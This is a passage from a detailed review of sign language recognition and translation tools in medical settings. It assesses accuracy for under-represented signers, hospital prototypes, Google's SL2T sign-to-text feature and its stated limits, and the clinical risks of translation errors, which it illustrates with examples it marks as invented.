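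The result is encouraging, but it is again an average. If a tenth of the videos showed left-handed signers, a 5-point improvement for those signers would raise the overall score by only half a point, not much more than the variation of up to 0.3 points between training runs. Separate scores for left-handed signers would have shown whether accuracy improved for them.

Some tests cannot show whether a system is less accurate for left-handed signers, because they include none. *Visual Alignment Constraint for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2021) notes that every signer in PHOENIX14, a widely used set of German weather forecasts, is right-handed. One of the 33 Icelandic signers was left-handed.

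Developers often flip training videos at random to imitate left-handed signers, as Atwell and colleagues did for I3D. On PHOENIX14, flipping reduced the error rate by about 0.6 percentage points, even though the dataset has no left-handed signers. Flipping is mostly harmless for single signs, but it could cause errors in medical translation. If a patient points to a pain on her left side, the flipped video shows her pointing to her right, but the written translation is still "left". A model trained on many such pairs could learn to ignore the side.

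An even larger group of patients may have to sign with one hand, for example because of a drip or a cast. Google DeepMind's announcement of SL2T gives no accuracy figures for either group.

### Dialects, late learners and children

A sign can have different meanings in different places. The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (2024) cites the sign for Portland in Maine, which signers elsewhere understand as "purple". One meaning can also have several signs, and one of the coalition's presenters had seen three or four for Colorado. A recogniser trained on only one of them would misread signers who used another.

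ASL Citizen is a poor test of how accuracy differs between signers. Almost half its participants came from the north-eastern United States, and they recorded signs from a fixed list, whereas patients use the signs they grew up with. Signing also changes over time (Northeastern University, 2026), so older patients may use signs that are rare in recent videos.

Some datasets leave out variation on purpose. Japanese Sign Language differs between regions and even between schools, but *JSL-DC* does not try to cover these differences because its first intended use is an app that teaches hearing parents one form of each sign. If a clinic reused the same data to recognize patients' signing, those regional and school variants would be missing.

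Translation systems have the same weakness. *SignDATA* (2026) repeats a warning that they may work less well for under-represented groups and miss regional variation. The British Deaf Association (2025) has asked how a system would handle regional BSL signs, and whether developers would study the signing of Black and ethnic minority people as closely as that of white people. These concerns are reasons to test, but they do not show how much accuracy is lost.

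People who learned to sign late may also sign differently. Atwell and colleagues cite research showing that learning a first language late affects a signer's grammar, and that late learners are less sensitive to verb agreement, which can show who did what to whom. A translation system trained mostly on fluent signers could misread a patient who does not mark verb agreement consistently, and confuse who gave a medicine with who took it.

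ASL Citizen provides little evidence about such patients because most participants described their ASL as level 6 or 7, and only two reported level 3 or 4. Google DeepMind trained SL2T on signers with different levels of proficiency, which should help, but it has not reported how accuracy varies between them.

The participants whose ages are known were all adults, so the study does not measure accuracy for children either. Children have shorter arms in proportion to their bodies than adults do, and young children may simplify handshapes they cannot yet make. Dividing coordinates by shoulder width corrects for a child's smaller size but not for these differences.

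### Illness and disability

When a condition affects a signer's hands, the tracker may misplace the fingers. Even if the tracker places them correctly, the recogniser may misidentify the sign because its training data did not include that form of it.

Manzone, Szymanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Hand Impairment and Occlusions on Hand Pose Estimation Accuracy*, tested five systems, including MediaPipe, that estimate the positions of finger joints. Thirteen people with spinal cord injuries in the neck and 15 uninjured people wore a headset with a camera while they picked up blocks, cards and marbles. The average error was about 13 millimetres, with no significant difference between the groups. For one system, WildHands, error rose with the severity of the impairment, by about 4 millimetres between the least and most impaired hands.

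This result is fairly encouraging for tracking, but it has limits. The researchers excluded two other people with spinal injuries because they could not keep their hands in view, a problem that could also affect a patient signing to a phone. MediaPipe returned no estimate for about 22% of the frames used in the comparison. The study was also too small to rule out a modest difference between the groups, and it tested participants picking up a marble rather than signing.

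Earlier results for other conditions are mixed. Manzone and colleagues cite a study in which a headset measured finger tapping accurately in healthy people but not in people with Parkinson's disease. In another study, a different headset tracked hand position and speed well in people who had had a stroke, even on the weakened side. Sign recognition needs accurate finger shapes as well as hand position and speed.

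Even with accurate tracking, a recogniser can misread signs when a physical condition changes how a patient forms them. If arthritis keeps a patient from straightening her index finger, a perfect tracker will record a bent finger, and the recogniser may output a sign that uses one. Tremor adds movement to signs that should be still, and some signs differ only in movement. If a patient is missing a finger, MediaPipe will still return coordinates for it.

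A system could instead learn from the individual patient. *Vision-Based Hand Gesture Customization from a Single Demonstration* (2024) describes software that lets people add a new gesture by demonstrating it once. A patient with stiff hands could in principle teach it her own signs for "pain" or "water". But the researchers tested nobody with a physical impairment, and a few gestures would not be enough for a conversation.

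Sick patients may be the group least like the people in the training data. The contributors to ASL Citizen sat in front of a camera and signed one word at a time. A patient in an emergency department may be lying down, slowed by medication, short of breath and signing with one hand. Several of these differences can occur together, and their combined effect on accuracy may be worse than tests of each one alone would suggest.

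Illness can also change how accurate a system is for the same person. A woman who uses sign dictation successfully every day may find that it fails after a stroke, when she most needs to describe her symptoms. Her earlier success could make staff trust the output more than they should.

Even a large general test would contain very few people like her. Suppose 10% of signers are left-handed and 5% have a marked tremor, and the two are unrelated. A test with 200 signers would include, on average, one left-handed person with a tremor. A developer who wants to know how accurately a system recognizes such patients' signing has to recruit them deliberately.

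## Systems built for hospitals and clinics

Engineers have been building sign recognisers for hospitals since at least 2015. Most of these systems recognise 50 signs or fewer. The most thorough review of them, *Innovations in Deaf Health Care Communication*, found none in routine use. The reviewers searched six databases in March 2025 and found 21,778 records. They included only 23 studies, because each had to describe a system for health care and test it on people or on videos of people. Ten systems were for general hospital care, eight for emergencies, four for primary care and one for psychiatric interviews.

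The reviewers also asked the research teams what had happened to their systems, and eight replied. Six had never put theirs into use, one was still developing a phone app, and one was redesigning its glove and hoped to sell it soon. The other 15 did not answer, so some of their systems may have progressed further than the published papers show.

### Accuracy and vocabulary

Accuracy ranged from 25% to 100% for camera systems. For depth cameras and gloves, it ranged from 72% to 99.7% according to the review's abstract, or 99.8% according to its results section. A hospital can learn very little from these ranges because the systems had such different tasks.

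| System | Signs | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian Sign Language, phone camera | 10 | Unclear whether the test signers were new to the system | 100% accuracy |
| Peruvian Sign Language, phone camera | 17 | Unclear whether the test signers were new to the system | 25% accuracy |
| SmartCall glove, ASL | 5 | The same 2 people in training and testing | 72% accuracy |
| Indian Sign Language, camera | 8 | The same 26 people in training and testing | 90.1% recall |
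| Arabic Sign Language, depth camera | 16 | Number of training signers not reported | 80.5% accuracy |
| Mexican Sign Language, depth camera | 43 | 12 people in training, different people in testing | 87.9% recall |

The only system with a perfect score appears to recognize ten signs. A small vocabulary makes the task easier but does not guarantee a good result, as the Peruvian system shows. The Mexican result is probably the most useful to a clinic because that system had the largest vocabulary in the table and was tested on new people, though it still missed about one sign in eight.

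Two of the highest figures for other sensors are hard to interpret. The 99.8% comes from a Sri Lankan emergency app, and the review does not give its vocabulary size. The best glove result, 92%, seems to be the share of translated sentences that readers found at least partly understandable, not a measure of sign recognition. Three Arabic speakers read 600 translated sentences and judged 80% understandable and another 12% partly understandable.

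A few teams attempted much larger vocabularies. A Saudi system covers 293 signs and has more than 145,000 videos, but only two people tested it. A Korean emergency system covers 419 words and 105 sentences. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto note in a paper for the *Third International Workshop on Automatic Translation for Signed and Spoken Languages* (2025) that the Korean system's 14 signers copied an expert's signing. Patients calling for help would have no expert to copy, so they may sign differently.

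### Emergency signs

Three Indian systems each recognise eight emergency words from ordinary video. All three used videos of 26 signers, probably the same videos, since one of the studies published its recordings as a dataset. The one in the table, from 2023, had a precision of 91.5%, so about one in 12 of its detections was wrong.

A 2022 study of the same task compared three kinds of network. The fastest, based on the object detector YOLO, processed 40 to 90 frames a second, quickly enough for use in an emergency. The system recognized two-handed signs better than one-handed ones, a disadvantage for patients with an injured arm or a drip in one hand.

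A patient might be able to summon help with eight words, but could not use them to tell a paramedic where the pain is, when it started or which drugs she has taken. A card with eight pictures would let her point to the same messages, with no risk of software misreading her.

Sign-to-911, an American system, recognises more than 550 signs. Its developers chose the vocabulary using transcripts of real emergency calls. The system runs on a phone and augmented-reality glasses, translates in both directions and has an average delay of 0.55 seconds. The Sri Lankan app, by comparison, took three to four seconds to respond after a gesture.

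Twelve people who tried Sign-to-911 rated their overall experience 4.6 out of 5 on average. Recognition was tested on the same six signers used for training, and the developers told the reviewers that the system had not been deployed. A caller could give far more detail with 550 signs than with eight, but the review classes the vocabulary as isolated words, so describing an accident fully would still be difficult.

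### A hospital reception desk

Süzgün, Özdemir and colleagues (2015) designed *HospiSign* for a hospital information desk in Turkey. The system made recognition easier by limiting the answers a patient can give. It consists of a computer, a touch screen and a Kinect depth camera. The screen shows a question in Turkish Sign Language, with videos of the possible answers below it. The patient signs one of the answers, and the system moves to the next question. At the end, it prints a summary for the staff.

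The recogniser stores eight recordings of each of 33 signs. It compares the patient's movement with these recordings using dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or compresses the timing of two movements to align them as closely as possible. It then selects the sign whose recording matches most closely.

The recogniser was 83% accurate when choosing among all 33 signs, and 84% to 100% accurate when limited to the possible answers to the current question. Accuracy did not depend only on the number of choices, since it was 98% for a group of nine answers and 84% for a group of four. The same research group later improved the recogniser to 97% accuracy on all 33 signs, in a test on six native signers with each left out of the training data in turn.

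Errors can still build up over a visit. If each answer has a 90% chance of being recognised correctly, a patient who answers four questions has only a 66% chance of getting through without an error:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The patient can go back and correct a mistake if she notices it. A mistake in the printed summary may be harder to spot, because some of the system's intended users read little Turkish.

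Five people tried HospiSign in five invented situations, such as visiting a friend or arriving with a fever. All of them completed every task, in about a minute on average. They rated the system highly, with averages such as 4.85 out of 5 for ease of use. Five whole-number ratings cannot average 4.85, and the paper does not explain the figure. It also does not state whether the five people were deaf.

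In one task, the testers had to ask for a blood test so that they could join a swimming pool, but the fixed menu offered this option only after the answer "I am sick". Most of them took about three minutes and made small errors. The developers corrected this problem, but patients still could not mention anything the menu left out, such as a bad reaction to a previous treatment. Since the answers were already on a touch screen, patients could have tapped them instead of signing, which would have avoided recognition errors.

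The signs came from BosphorusSign, a collection of Turkish signs for health care and finance. According to the master's thesis *Human-computer interaction platform for the hearing impaired* (2016), BosphorusSign's makers consulted linguists, native signers and specialists in both fields. Family doctors and a deaf sign language teacher advised on HospiSign's scenarios.

### Psychiatric interviews

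Psychiatrists need longer answers from patients than receptionists do. *Context-Aware Automatic Sign Language Video Transcription in Psychiatric Interviews* (Pikoulis, Bifis and colleagues, 2022) describes a system designed to recognise whole sentences in Greek Sign Language without translating them. The system compares the patient's answer with recorded sentences and returns the text of the closest match.

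Two psychiatrists helped write 21 interview scripts about anxiety, stress and depression. The scripts contain 945 different sentences. Six native signers and two interpreters acted out the scripts, and no patients took part.

MediaPipe first tracks the signer's dominant hand, and the software reduces each frame to 15 distances that describe the handshape. It then sorts the handshapes into 125 types and calculates the share of frames that contain each type. To compare a new answer with a stored sentence, it adds up the differences between their shares:

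D = Σₖ |fₖ − gₖ|

Here fₖ is the share of frames with handshape k in the new video, and gₖ is the share in the stored one. The system returns the sentence with the smallest D.

This method ignores the order of the signs, so it could confuse "Before the pill I slept badly, and now I sleep well" with "Before the pill I slept well, and now I sleep badly", which may use almost the same handshapes. The first sentence describes a treatment that works, and the second a possible side effect. The method also discards the face, the other hand and the position of the signs, so it cannot detect a headshake that means "not".

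The researchers improved the results by having the system search only the answers that matched the topic of the doctor's question, such as symptoms. They tested each of the eight signers against recordings of the other seven. When they supplied the correct topic, the system found the right sentence 60% to 70% of the time for most signers.

In a real interview, software would have to work out the topic. The team's classifier did this correctly for 60.9% of the doctor's questions. If a wrong topic always leads to a wrong sentence, and the system finds the right sentence 65% of the time when the topic is correct, overall accuracy would be:

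0.609 × 0.65 ≈ 40%

Supplying the correct topic raised accuracy by more than 20% in most cases, but a wrong topic could cancel much or all of that gain. The right sentence was among the first three results about 80% of the time, so the system could let the patient choose among them, provided she read Greek well enough to pick the right one.

A patient also could not use the system to say anything beyond its stored sentences. If she described suicidal thoughts in a way that nobody had recorded, the system would still return the closest stored sentence.

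### Brazilian Sign Language

A Brazilian team built a recogniser for 50 health-related signs in Libras, the country's main sign language. *Innovations in Deaf Health Care Communication* describes its 2024 version, which uses ordinary video and captures the face and body as well as the hands. An earlier version, trained on the same recordings, had a recall of 98.8%. The team reported better results with the 2024 version, which they tested by dividing their recordings into training and test sets.

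This design is more complete in several ways than the Indian emergency systems. The developers based the vocabulary on real situations, considered the differences between Libras and Portuguese grammar, and included a set procedure for communicating with deaf patients in emergencies. The review lists the system as working in both directions.

However, the patient can use only 50 signs and has to make them one at a time. Even if they include "pain" and "medicine", the separate words would not tell the doctor whether the pain began before or after the patient took the medicine. The patient might need to explain that to report an allergic reaction. The team did not reply to the reviewers' questions about whether anyone was using the system.

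Another Brazilian project, Captar-Libras, is developing video communication for deaf patients to use before they see a doctor. It also helped fund the review.

### What the studies left out

Eight of the 23 systems tracked points on the face, but only one study, of Mexican Sign Language, explicitly treated facial expression as grammar, using it to identify tense. Most of the others would therefore miss the headshake in "I am not allergic to penicillin", even if they recognized every sign.

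Only six systems supported communication in both directions. With the others, a doctor might learn that a patient has chest pain but could not use the system to ask how long it has lasted. Consultations depend heavily on follow-up questions like this, and accurate recognition of single signs does not make up for being unable to ask them.

None of the studies reported how the system recovers from a crash, whether it stores and later deletes the patient's video, or how much it cost to develop. Doctors helped choose the vocabulary in only four studies, and deaf people helped choose it only for HospiSign.

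No study objectively compared communication with and without the system, which is the most serious gap for a hospital. A recogniser could be 95% accurate and still make an appointment worse, for example if staff relied on it and stopped booking interpreters. To measure the benefit, researchers could randomly assign deaf patients to the system or to a qualified interpreter. Afterwards, a Deaf researcher could ask each patient in sign language what they had tried to say and what they had understood, then compare the answers with the doctor's notes.

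### The doctor's side of the conversation

BabelDr, a translation system developed at the University of Geneva and Geneva University Hospitals, does not use sign recognition. The hospital originally wanted it for patients who spoke other languages. In *PaSCo1*, David, Bouillon and colleagues (2025) describe a partial version for Swiss French Sign Language.

The doctor asks a question aloud in French. Speech recognition converts it to text, and the software finds the closest match among 11,089 sentences that people have already translated. Before the patient sees the translation, the doctor checks that the match has the intended meaning, which gives the doctor a chance to catch speech-recognition errors.

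A deaf nurse signed the videos after working on the translations with a doctor, an interpreter and two deaf language experts. Deaf sign language teachers checked that the videos were easy to understand, and seven focus groups led to further changes. The finished collection has 2,031 questions and instructions and lasts almost five hours.

The collection covers only 18% of BabelDr's sentences, and coverage varies by subject: 63% of the sentences about COVID, 33% of those about injuries and 5% of those about habits. A team of deaf students was translating another 1,730 sentences in 2025.

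The videos do not help the doctor understand a signed answer, so they work best for questions the patient can answer with a nod, such as "Do you take vitamins every day?" An open question such as "What happened?" still needs an interpreter. Doctors have used the system to interview Deaf patients, and BabelDr's *Transcriptions of Medical Interviews with Deaf Patients* (2024) makes the transcripts available to other researchers.

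Animated signers, or avatars, could cover many more sentences, because developers can change one sign without filming a person again. Geneva's software can generate more than 1.2 million signed sentences from 608 signs and about 450 grammar rules. In a questionnaire described in *Healthcare Accessibility for the Deaf* (Ji, Bouillon and Seligman, 2023), Deaf respondents preferred videos of people but thought avatars could be useful in medicine. A Dutch hospital prototype uses both, with human signers for questions on ethical issues. At the *Third International Workshop on Automatic Translation for Signed and Spoken Languages*, Gomèr Otterspeer, a Deaf engineer at the University of Amsterdam, described avatars for medicine leaflets. His team reuses a recorded sentence and replaces only the part that changes, such as "1 in 10,000" with "1 in 100". Focus groups then try to tell the edited versions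 from natural recordings. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim already uses an avatar to explain some of its package inserts, according to 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*. The article's example is a medicine for pets, and it reports no test of how well viewers understood the avatar. For now, avatars are therefore better suited to information that Deaf experts can check in advance than to a doctor's unscripted answers.

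### Looking for dementia in a patient's signing

Software can also analyse how a patient signs without interpreting what they say. Liang, Angelopoulou and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *A Multi-modal Machine Learning Approach and Toolkit to Automate Recognition* to look for early indications of dementia in BSL users. Few clinicians can assess a patient in BSL, and the quality of an interpreter can affect the result of a memory test. A system that needs no translation could avoid both problems.

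The researchers used videos of 40 signers aged 60 to 90. Twenty-one were healthy and 19 had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking or memory that can precede dementia. A cognitive test in BSL had identified nine of the 19, and doctors had diagnosed the other ten. The researchers cut each 20-minute video into four or five clips, 162 in total.

OpenPose tracked the signer's wrists, and the software drew their paths as a picture. An image-recognition network then classified each picture as coming from a healthy or an impaired signer. The team also measured movement of the face and elbows, but the pictures in the reported test showed only the paths of the hands.

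The network classified 29 of 33 test clips (87.9%) correctly. A much simpler network reached 86.2%. The researchers divided the clips at random, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

The network also classified 24 clips of six new people, only one of whom was impaired, and got 21 right (87.5%). But 21 of the clips showed healthy people, so labeling every clip healthy would have given the same score. The network flagged two of the impaired person's three clips, and its average score for each person gave the right answer for all six. One impaired person is too few to estimate how many cases the system would miss.

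False alarms are another concern. Two of the five healthy signers had a clip that the network classified as impaired. If a clinic screened 1,000 older signers, 100 of them impaired, and the system was right for 88% of each group, it would flag 88 impaired signers and 108 healthy ones, so more than half of those flagged would be healthy.

The impaired signers in the study tended to use less space, pause more and move their faces less. Healthy signers can also do all of these things. The study did not test the possible explanations in the right-hand column below.

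| Possible symptom | Other explanations |
|---|---|
| Small hand movements | A stiff shoulder, or a wish to keep the conversation private |
| Frequent pauses | Thinking about a difficult question, or watching the other person sign |
| Elbows close to the body | An armchair, a narrow bed or a habit of signing compactly |
| Little facial movement | Few questions or negative sentences in the clip, or a low mood |

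The position of the camera could also produce a false symptom. The software measures facial movement as the average change in a distance, such as the gap between the lips, from one frame to the next:

facial movement = Σ |dₜ₊₁ − dₜ| / T

Here dₜ is the distance in frame t, and T is the number of frames. The formula does not correct for how far the signer sits from the camera, so a signer twice as far away would seem half as expressive.

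The videos came from three collections. If most of the healthy people came from one and most of the impaired people from another, the network could have learned differences in how the researchers filmed them. The paper does not report how many healthy and impaired people came from each collection.

Facial movement also depends on what a person is signing, because it is part of the grammar. A patient who answers questions with plain statements may raise her eyebrows much less than one who asks questions. *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent’s Affective and Linguistic Expressions* used a more careful method for ASL. The researchers first identified questions, negative sentences and other places where a signer would normally use the face or body, then checked whether the expected expression was there. A dementia test could do the same instead of averaging movement over a whole clip, but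 a person or a reliable recogniser would then have to understand the signing.

Liang and colleagues suggest that their method could also screen for stroke and Parkinson's disease. This makes a positive result harder to interpret, since slow or restricted movement could be a sign of any of these conditions or none. A doctor could learn more by comparing a patient's current signing with earlier videos, because a naturally compact signing style would appear in both.

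## Sign-to-text on consumer phones and its stated limits

Most of the hospital recognisers were never used outside the laboratory, but Google has put a far more capable translator on ordinary phones. Its sign-to-text feature uses SL2T to translate ASL into written English, at no extra cost on supported phones. Google built it for everyday dictation and conversation, but Deaf patients also take their phones to hospital, so staff may read its translations before anyone has decided whether it is safe to use there.

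### The release

Google announced the feature on 12 August 2026 for its Pixel 11 phones. It works in two apps: Gboard, Google's on-screen keyboard, and Live Transcribe, which captions nearby speech. With Gboard, people can sign wherever they would otherwise type, for example in a message, a web search or a question to Google's AI assistant, Gemini.

At first, sign-to-text was available only on brand-new phones in some countries. The folding model, the Pixel 11 Pro Fold, started at $1,899, according to Gangwar's *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text* (2026).

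On 1 December, Google extended the feature to some other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones. They need Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, a package of AI features found on only a few recent models. *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter* (Schenck, 2026) lists the likely phones as the Pixel 10 series, Samsung's 2026 folding phones and Galaxy S26 series, and Motorola's Signature 27. Google's Android website mentions only Gboard for this expansion, so these phones may not support signing in Live Transcribe.

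Many deaf patients still cannot use sign-to-text. It does not run on iPhones or older Android phones, and it translates only from ASL to English, so it does not work for a BSL user in England even on a supported phone. Google plans to add more languages but gave no dates in its announcement.

### From the camera to the edited text

Suppose a patient wants to send her clinic the message "I have run out of my blood pressure tablets. Can I get more before Friday?" She first adds sign-to-text to the Gboard toolbar, as Yuan (2026) explains in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*. She then opens a message, taps the sign language icon and signs to the front camera with one hand while holding the phone in the other.

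The phone discards the video and sends only her landmarks to Google's server, so she needs an internet connection, which she may not have everywhere in a hospital. She also needs enough light. Android Authority's *Gboard could soon be able to understand sign language* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of the app contained the warning "Poor lighting. Try moving to a brighter spot."

SL2T's translation appears in the message box. If it reads "on Friday" instead of "before Friday", she can switch to typing and correct it before she sends the message, according to Now Toronto. The clinic receives only the final version, which looks like any other text message, so a nurse who finds a sentence odd may attribute it to the patient's English rather than to a translation error.

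In a face-to-face conversation, the patient may have less chance to check the translation. With Live Transcribe, she reads captions of what the doctor says and signs her reply. On the Pixel 11 Pro Fold, the translation of her signing also appears on the outer screen, where the doctor can read it. Neither Yuan nor Gangwar mentions the signer approving the text before it appears there. Without that step, the doctor could read a mistake while the patient is still signing and move on to the next question before she notices it.

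| | Message through Gboard | Conversation with a Pixel 11 Pro Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Sees the English as she signs and can edit it before sending | Sees the English as she signs |
| Google's server | Receives landmark coordinates and returns text | Receives landmark coordinates and returns text |
| Doctor or nurse | Sees only the text she sends | Sees her signing and the translation, possibly before she has checked it |

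### The advisory committee and its report

Sam Sepah, a Deaf Google employee, conceived the project, and Deaf partners helped collect the data. Google set up the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee, which brings together Deaf organisations and subject experts from several countries. According to Google DeepMind, the committee directly influences what the developers work on.

Google and the committee wrote an impact report on the abilities and limits of SL2T 1.0, the released version. Google plans to do the same for every major sign language release. The report is much franker than the company's product pages, but it is not independent, because Google makes the product and set up the committee.

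*Not What a Child Expressed* (Memon, Vo and colleagues, 2026) examines the stated limits of SL2T. One is that it can miss non-manual markers of negation, which would include the headshake in the penicillin answer.

The table shows how some of the other limits could affect a patient. The examples are invented.

| Limit in the impact report | Possible effect at a clinic |
|---|---|
| SL2T handles each 60-second clip separately | A patient places her mother on the left in one clip and points left in the next, and the model cannot tell whom she means |
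| It has no record of the conversation so far | A doctor asks about hydroxyzine, and the model has to read the patient's fingerspelled reply without knowing the question |
| It can produce text that nobody signed | A patient scratches her arm while thinking, and a word appears |
| It guesses how to complete fingerspelled names | A receptionist receives a common surname in place of a rare one and opens the wrong record |
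| It can complete a phrase too early | A patient signs that she takes aspirin and then adds "never", but the text already reads "I take aspirin" |
| It handles regional signs inconsistently | A patient's local sign for a food she is allergic to comes out as something else |

A minute is long enough for most text messages, but a patient might take five minutes to describe an illness. If she signs "last year" only at the beginning, the last four of the five clips won't include when the events happened, and SL2T may translate them in the present tense. She could avoid this by repeating the date every minute, but she would have to know about the limit, and signing that way would be unnatural.

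Without conversation history, the model also lacks useful context. Human interpreters hear the doctor's question, so they know what kind of answer to expect. SL2T translates the reply without using the question, even though Live Transcribe captions that question on the same phone.

### Children

The impact report states that SL2T was "neither trained nor formally evaluated on signers under 18 years of age". A children's hospital therefore has no evidence of how well SL2T works for its patients. Children are also less able than adults to check the English output.

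Memon and colleagues worry about what happens when software acts on the translation. In their hypothetical example, a child tells an AI assistant that a man from an online game keeps asking for her home address and wants her to keep it secret. She does not want to tell him and asks what to do. The translation reverses her refusal and omits her question. The safety software then warns the child about her own behaviour, when it should have offered her support.

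The same could happen with a hospital's online symptom checker if a translation turned "I don't want to be alone tonight" into "I want to be alone tonight". The researchers found no public evaluation of sign language translation combined with child-safety software. They have proposed a test using 24 to 36 invented scenarios signed by adults, starting with Australian Sign Language, but have not yet run it.

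### Checking a translation in a second language

Google relies on the user to catch errors. According to Memon and colleagues, the impact report includes the caveat that this "presumes that the user possesses functional English literacy". Reading levels vary widely among Deaf signers, so that assumption does not hold for every patient.

The number of errors that reach the clinic depends on both the model and the reader:

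errors sent = errors made × (1 − share the user catches)

If SL2T made a serious error in 10 of every 100 messages, a patient who caught 90% of the errors would send one seriously wrong message, while a patient who caught 40% would send six. These figures are invented, but they show that the same software can be much less safe for one patient than for another, even if it translates both patients' signing equally well.

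A patient with limited English could probably check a short sentence such as "I am not allergic to penicillin", but she might not notice a wrong tense, such as "I take blood thinners" in place of "I took blood thinners". Drug names are hard even for good readers. A patient who is unsure how to spell "hydroxyzine" may well accept "hydralazine".

People who write English easily can already type, so they mainly gain speed and comfort from signing. Those who find English difficult gain the most, because they can express themselves fully in ASL, but they are the least able to check the English translation.

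This does not mean that they should type instead, since their typed English may contain errors too. But a nurse who reads an ungrammatical message can see that something may be wrong and ask about it. SL2T produces fluent English even when its translation is wrong, so the nurse has no reason to ask.

These patients could check the translation better by seeing the English translated back into ASL, but the released feature translates only from ASL to English. Google is working on generating sign language, but research systems still produce signing that viewers find hard to understand.

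Patients who struggle to check the translation may also struggle to read a written warning about it. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) recommends that developers describe a system's limitations and intended uses in sign language video as well as in text. For example, a short ASL video shown when a person first turns on the feature could explain that SL2T does not retain anything signed more than a minute earlier.

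### Early reactions

According to Google, its own testers found signing with the feature faster, more natural and more enjoyable than typing in English. The company did not publish how often they had to correct the text.

Since the release, most published accounts have come from technology journalists. Keverenge (2026), in *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo*, describes a Reddit video in which the phone keeps up with a signer and the translated phrases appear in Gboard. The video shows that the feature works outside Google's own demonstrations, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because it is a single example and people are more likely to share a demonstration that went well.

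Schenck tells readers that their phone is ready to be an "on-demand ASL interpreter". That description is misleading for a clinic because sign-to-text does not sign the doctor's words to the patient or ask her to repeat something unclear, as an interpreter can.

A more useful trial would ask Deaf people with different levels of English to check and send messages of their own choosing. Researchers could then interview them in ASL about what they had meant and count the errors that remained in the sent text. SL2T's benchmark scores measure its output before anyone has corrected it, so they do not measure how well the checking works.

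### "Low-stakes" use in a hospital

*Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026) gives the tool's intended limit in its headline. That limit clearly excludes consultations about a diagnosis, a drug or consent to surgery.

People who see only the product page may not learn of this limit. In a footnote on the Android website, Google tells users to "check responses" and warns that "results may vary", but does not mention medical use. Google is stricter in the next footnote, on letting Gemini carry out everyday tasks, where it tells users to "supervise closely" and sets a minimum age of 18. The sign-to-text footnote sets no minimum age, although nobody formally evaluated SL2T on children.

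Even a patient who knows the limit may find it hard to apply, because the stakes depend on what she says and can change within a sentence. Suppose she signs to the receptionist, "Sorry I'm late, I got dizzy on the stairs." The apology is low-stakes, but the dizziness could be caused by a heart problem or a drug. If SL2T leaves out the second half, the receptionist sees only the apology and has no reason to call a nurse.

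A patient at home, with no clinic involved, can sign a web search about side effects or sign a question to Gemini, such as "I missed my warfarin yesterday. Should I take two today?" If the translation changes "missed" to "took", Gemini will answer a different question. The patient might notice the error, but only if she reads the reply closely.

A hospital cannot realistically keep out sign-to-text on patients' own phones, but it can decide how staff use the output. For example, a receptionist could use it to learn that a patient needs an interpreter and when she could come back. Staff should not take her use of sign-to-text as evidence that she can manage without an interpreter. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* warns of a two-tier system, in which some deaf people get good human interpreters while others have to rely on inadequate automated tools.

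A rule that limits sign-to-text to low-stakes conversations is hardest to apply in emergencies. If a patient arrives at night with chest pain and the interpreter is an hour away, the alternatives may be pen and paper or a frightened relative. An imperfect translation could then help, if staff treat it as a clue and keep trying to reach an interpreter. A doctor who sees "My chest hurts" can examine her and order an electrocardiogram, with little harm done if the translation was wrong. But if the translation is "I agree to the operation", no examination can confirm that she understood what she was agreeing to.

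## Translation errors in a medical conversation and the safeguards against them

Suppose a patient is due for a general anaesthetic at noon, and a nurse asks when she last ate. She signs "9 this morning". In ASL, the numbers 6 and 9 differ in which finger touches the thumb, and her hand is turned partly away from the phone's camera. The translation software writes "I last ate at 6 this morning."

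Hospitals commonly ask for six hours without solid food, so the answer appears safe. The nurse does not know ASL and sees nothing wrong with the translated sentence. The patient may not have seen the screen, or may have missed one wrong digit. The anaesthetist goes ahead, and food from the patient's stomach could enter her lungs while she is unconscious. A second question in a different form, such as "Have you eaten anything since 7?", would probably have exposed the mistake, because the patient could have answered with a nod.

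This example is invented. No hospital is known to use a sign language recogniser routinely, and sign-to-text on phones is only months old, so any account of the harm these tools could do is mostly inference. The documented cases involve human interpreters, patients who had no interpreter, and machine translation between written languages.

### Which errors matter most

When a doctor takes a history, the worst error is usually an omission, because nobody follows up on a symptom that was never translated. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* describes recordings of 13 paediatric visits with Spanish interpreters, some of whom left out questions about drug allergies. Losing one word can also matter. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* gives the example of "intermittent", which distinguishes pain that comes and goes from constant pain. In ASL, a patient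 may show that difference through the movement of the sign, so software that misread the movement could lose it.

The most dangerous error for consent is turning a question or a condition into agreement. In a hypothetical case, a patient might sign "If it's cancer, take the ovary out", with raised eyebrows marking the "if". Software that missed the eyebrows could write "It's cancer, take the ovary out", and a surgeon might treat that as consent whatever the biopsy shows. *Communication barriers for d/Deaf people with cancer* documents an error in what a patient was told. That patient would have chosen differently if the interpreter had conveyed "high risks" accurately.

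The critical details in medication instructions are the dose, the timing and where the medicine goes. One interpreter in the paediatric recordings told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a feeding tube was translated as a "test tube" in a warning to check its position before each feed. Google's sign-to-text does not translate into sign language, but a signing avatar does and could make the same kind of mistake.

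In emergency triage, where staff sort patients by urgency, understating a symptom is usually worse than overstating it. If severe chest pain is translated as "my chest is uncomfortable", the patient may wait for hours, while the opposite error might lead to an unnecessary test. Signers show severity partly on the face. Judging from how these systems work, one that reads facial expressions poorly is therefore likely to understate severity.

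A psychiatrist needs to know how a patient expresses herself as well as what she says, so the worst errors make a coherent person seem disordered or hide real disorder. *Misinterpretation of Psychiatric Illness in Deaf Patients* (Anglemyer and Crespi, 2018) describes a 26-year-old Deaf man who went to a Florida hospital with pain and anxiety. There was no interpreter. He signed angrily and told staff aloud that he had been "hearing voices", which he attributed to his pain. The emergency doctor recorded psychosis, placed him under an involuntary hold and ordered a sedative injection. By his account, nobody explained any of this until he saw an interpreter nearly 12 hours later.

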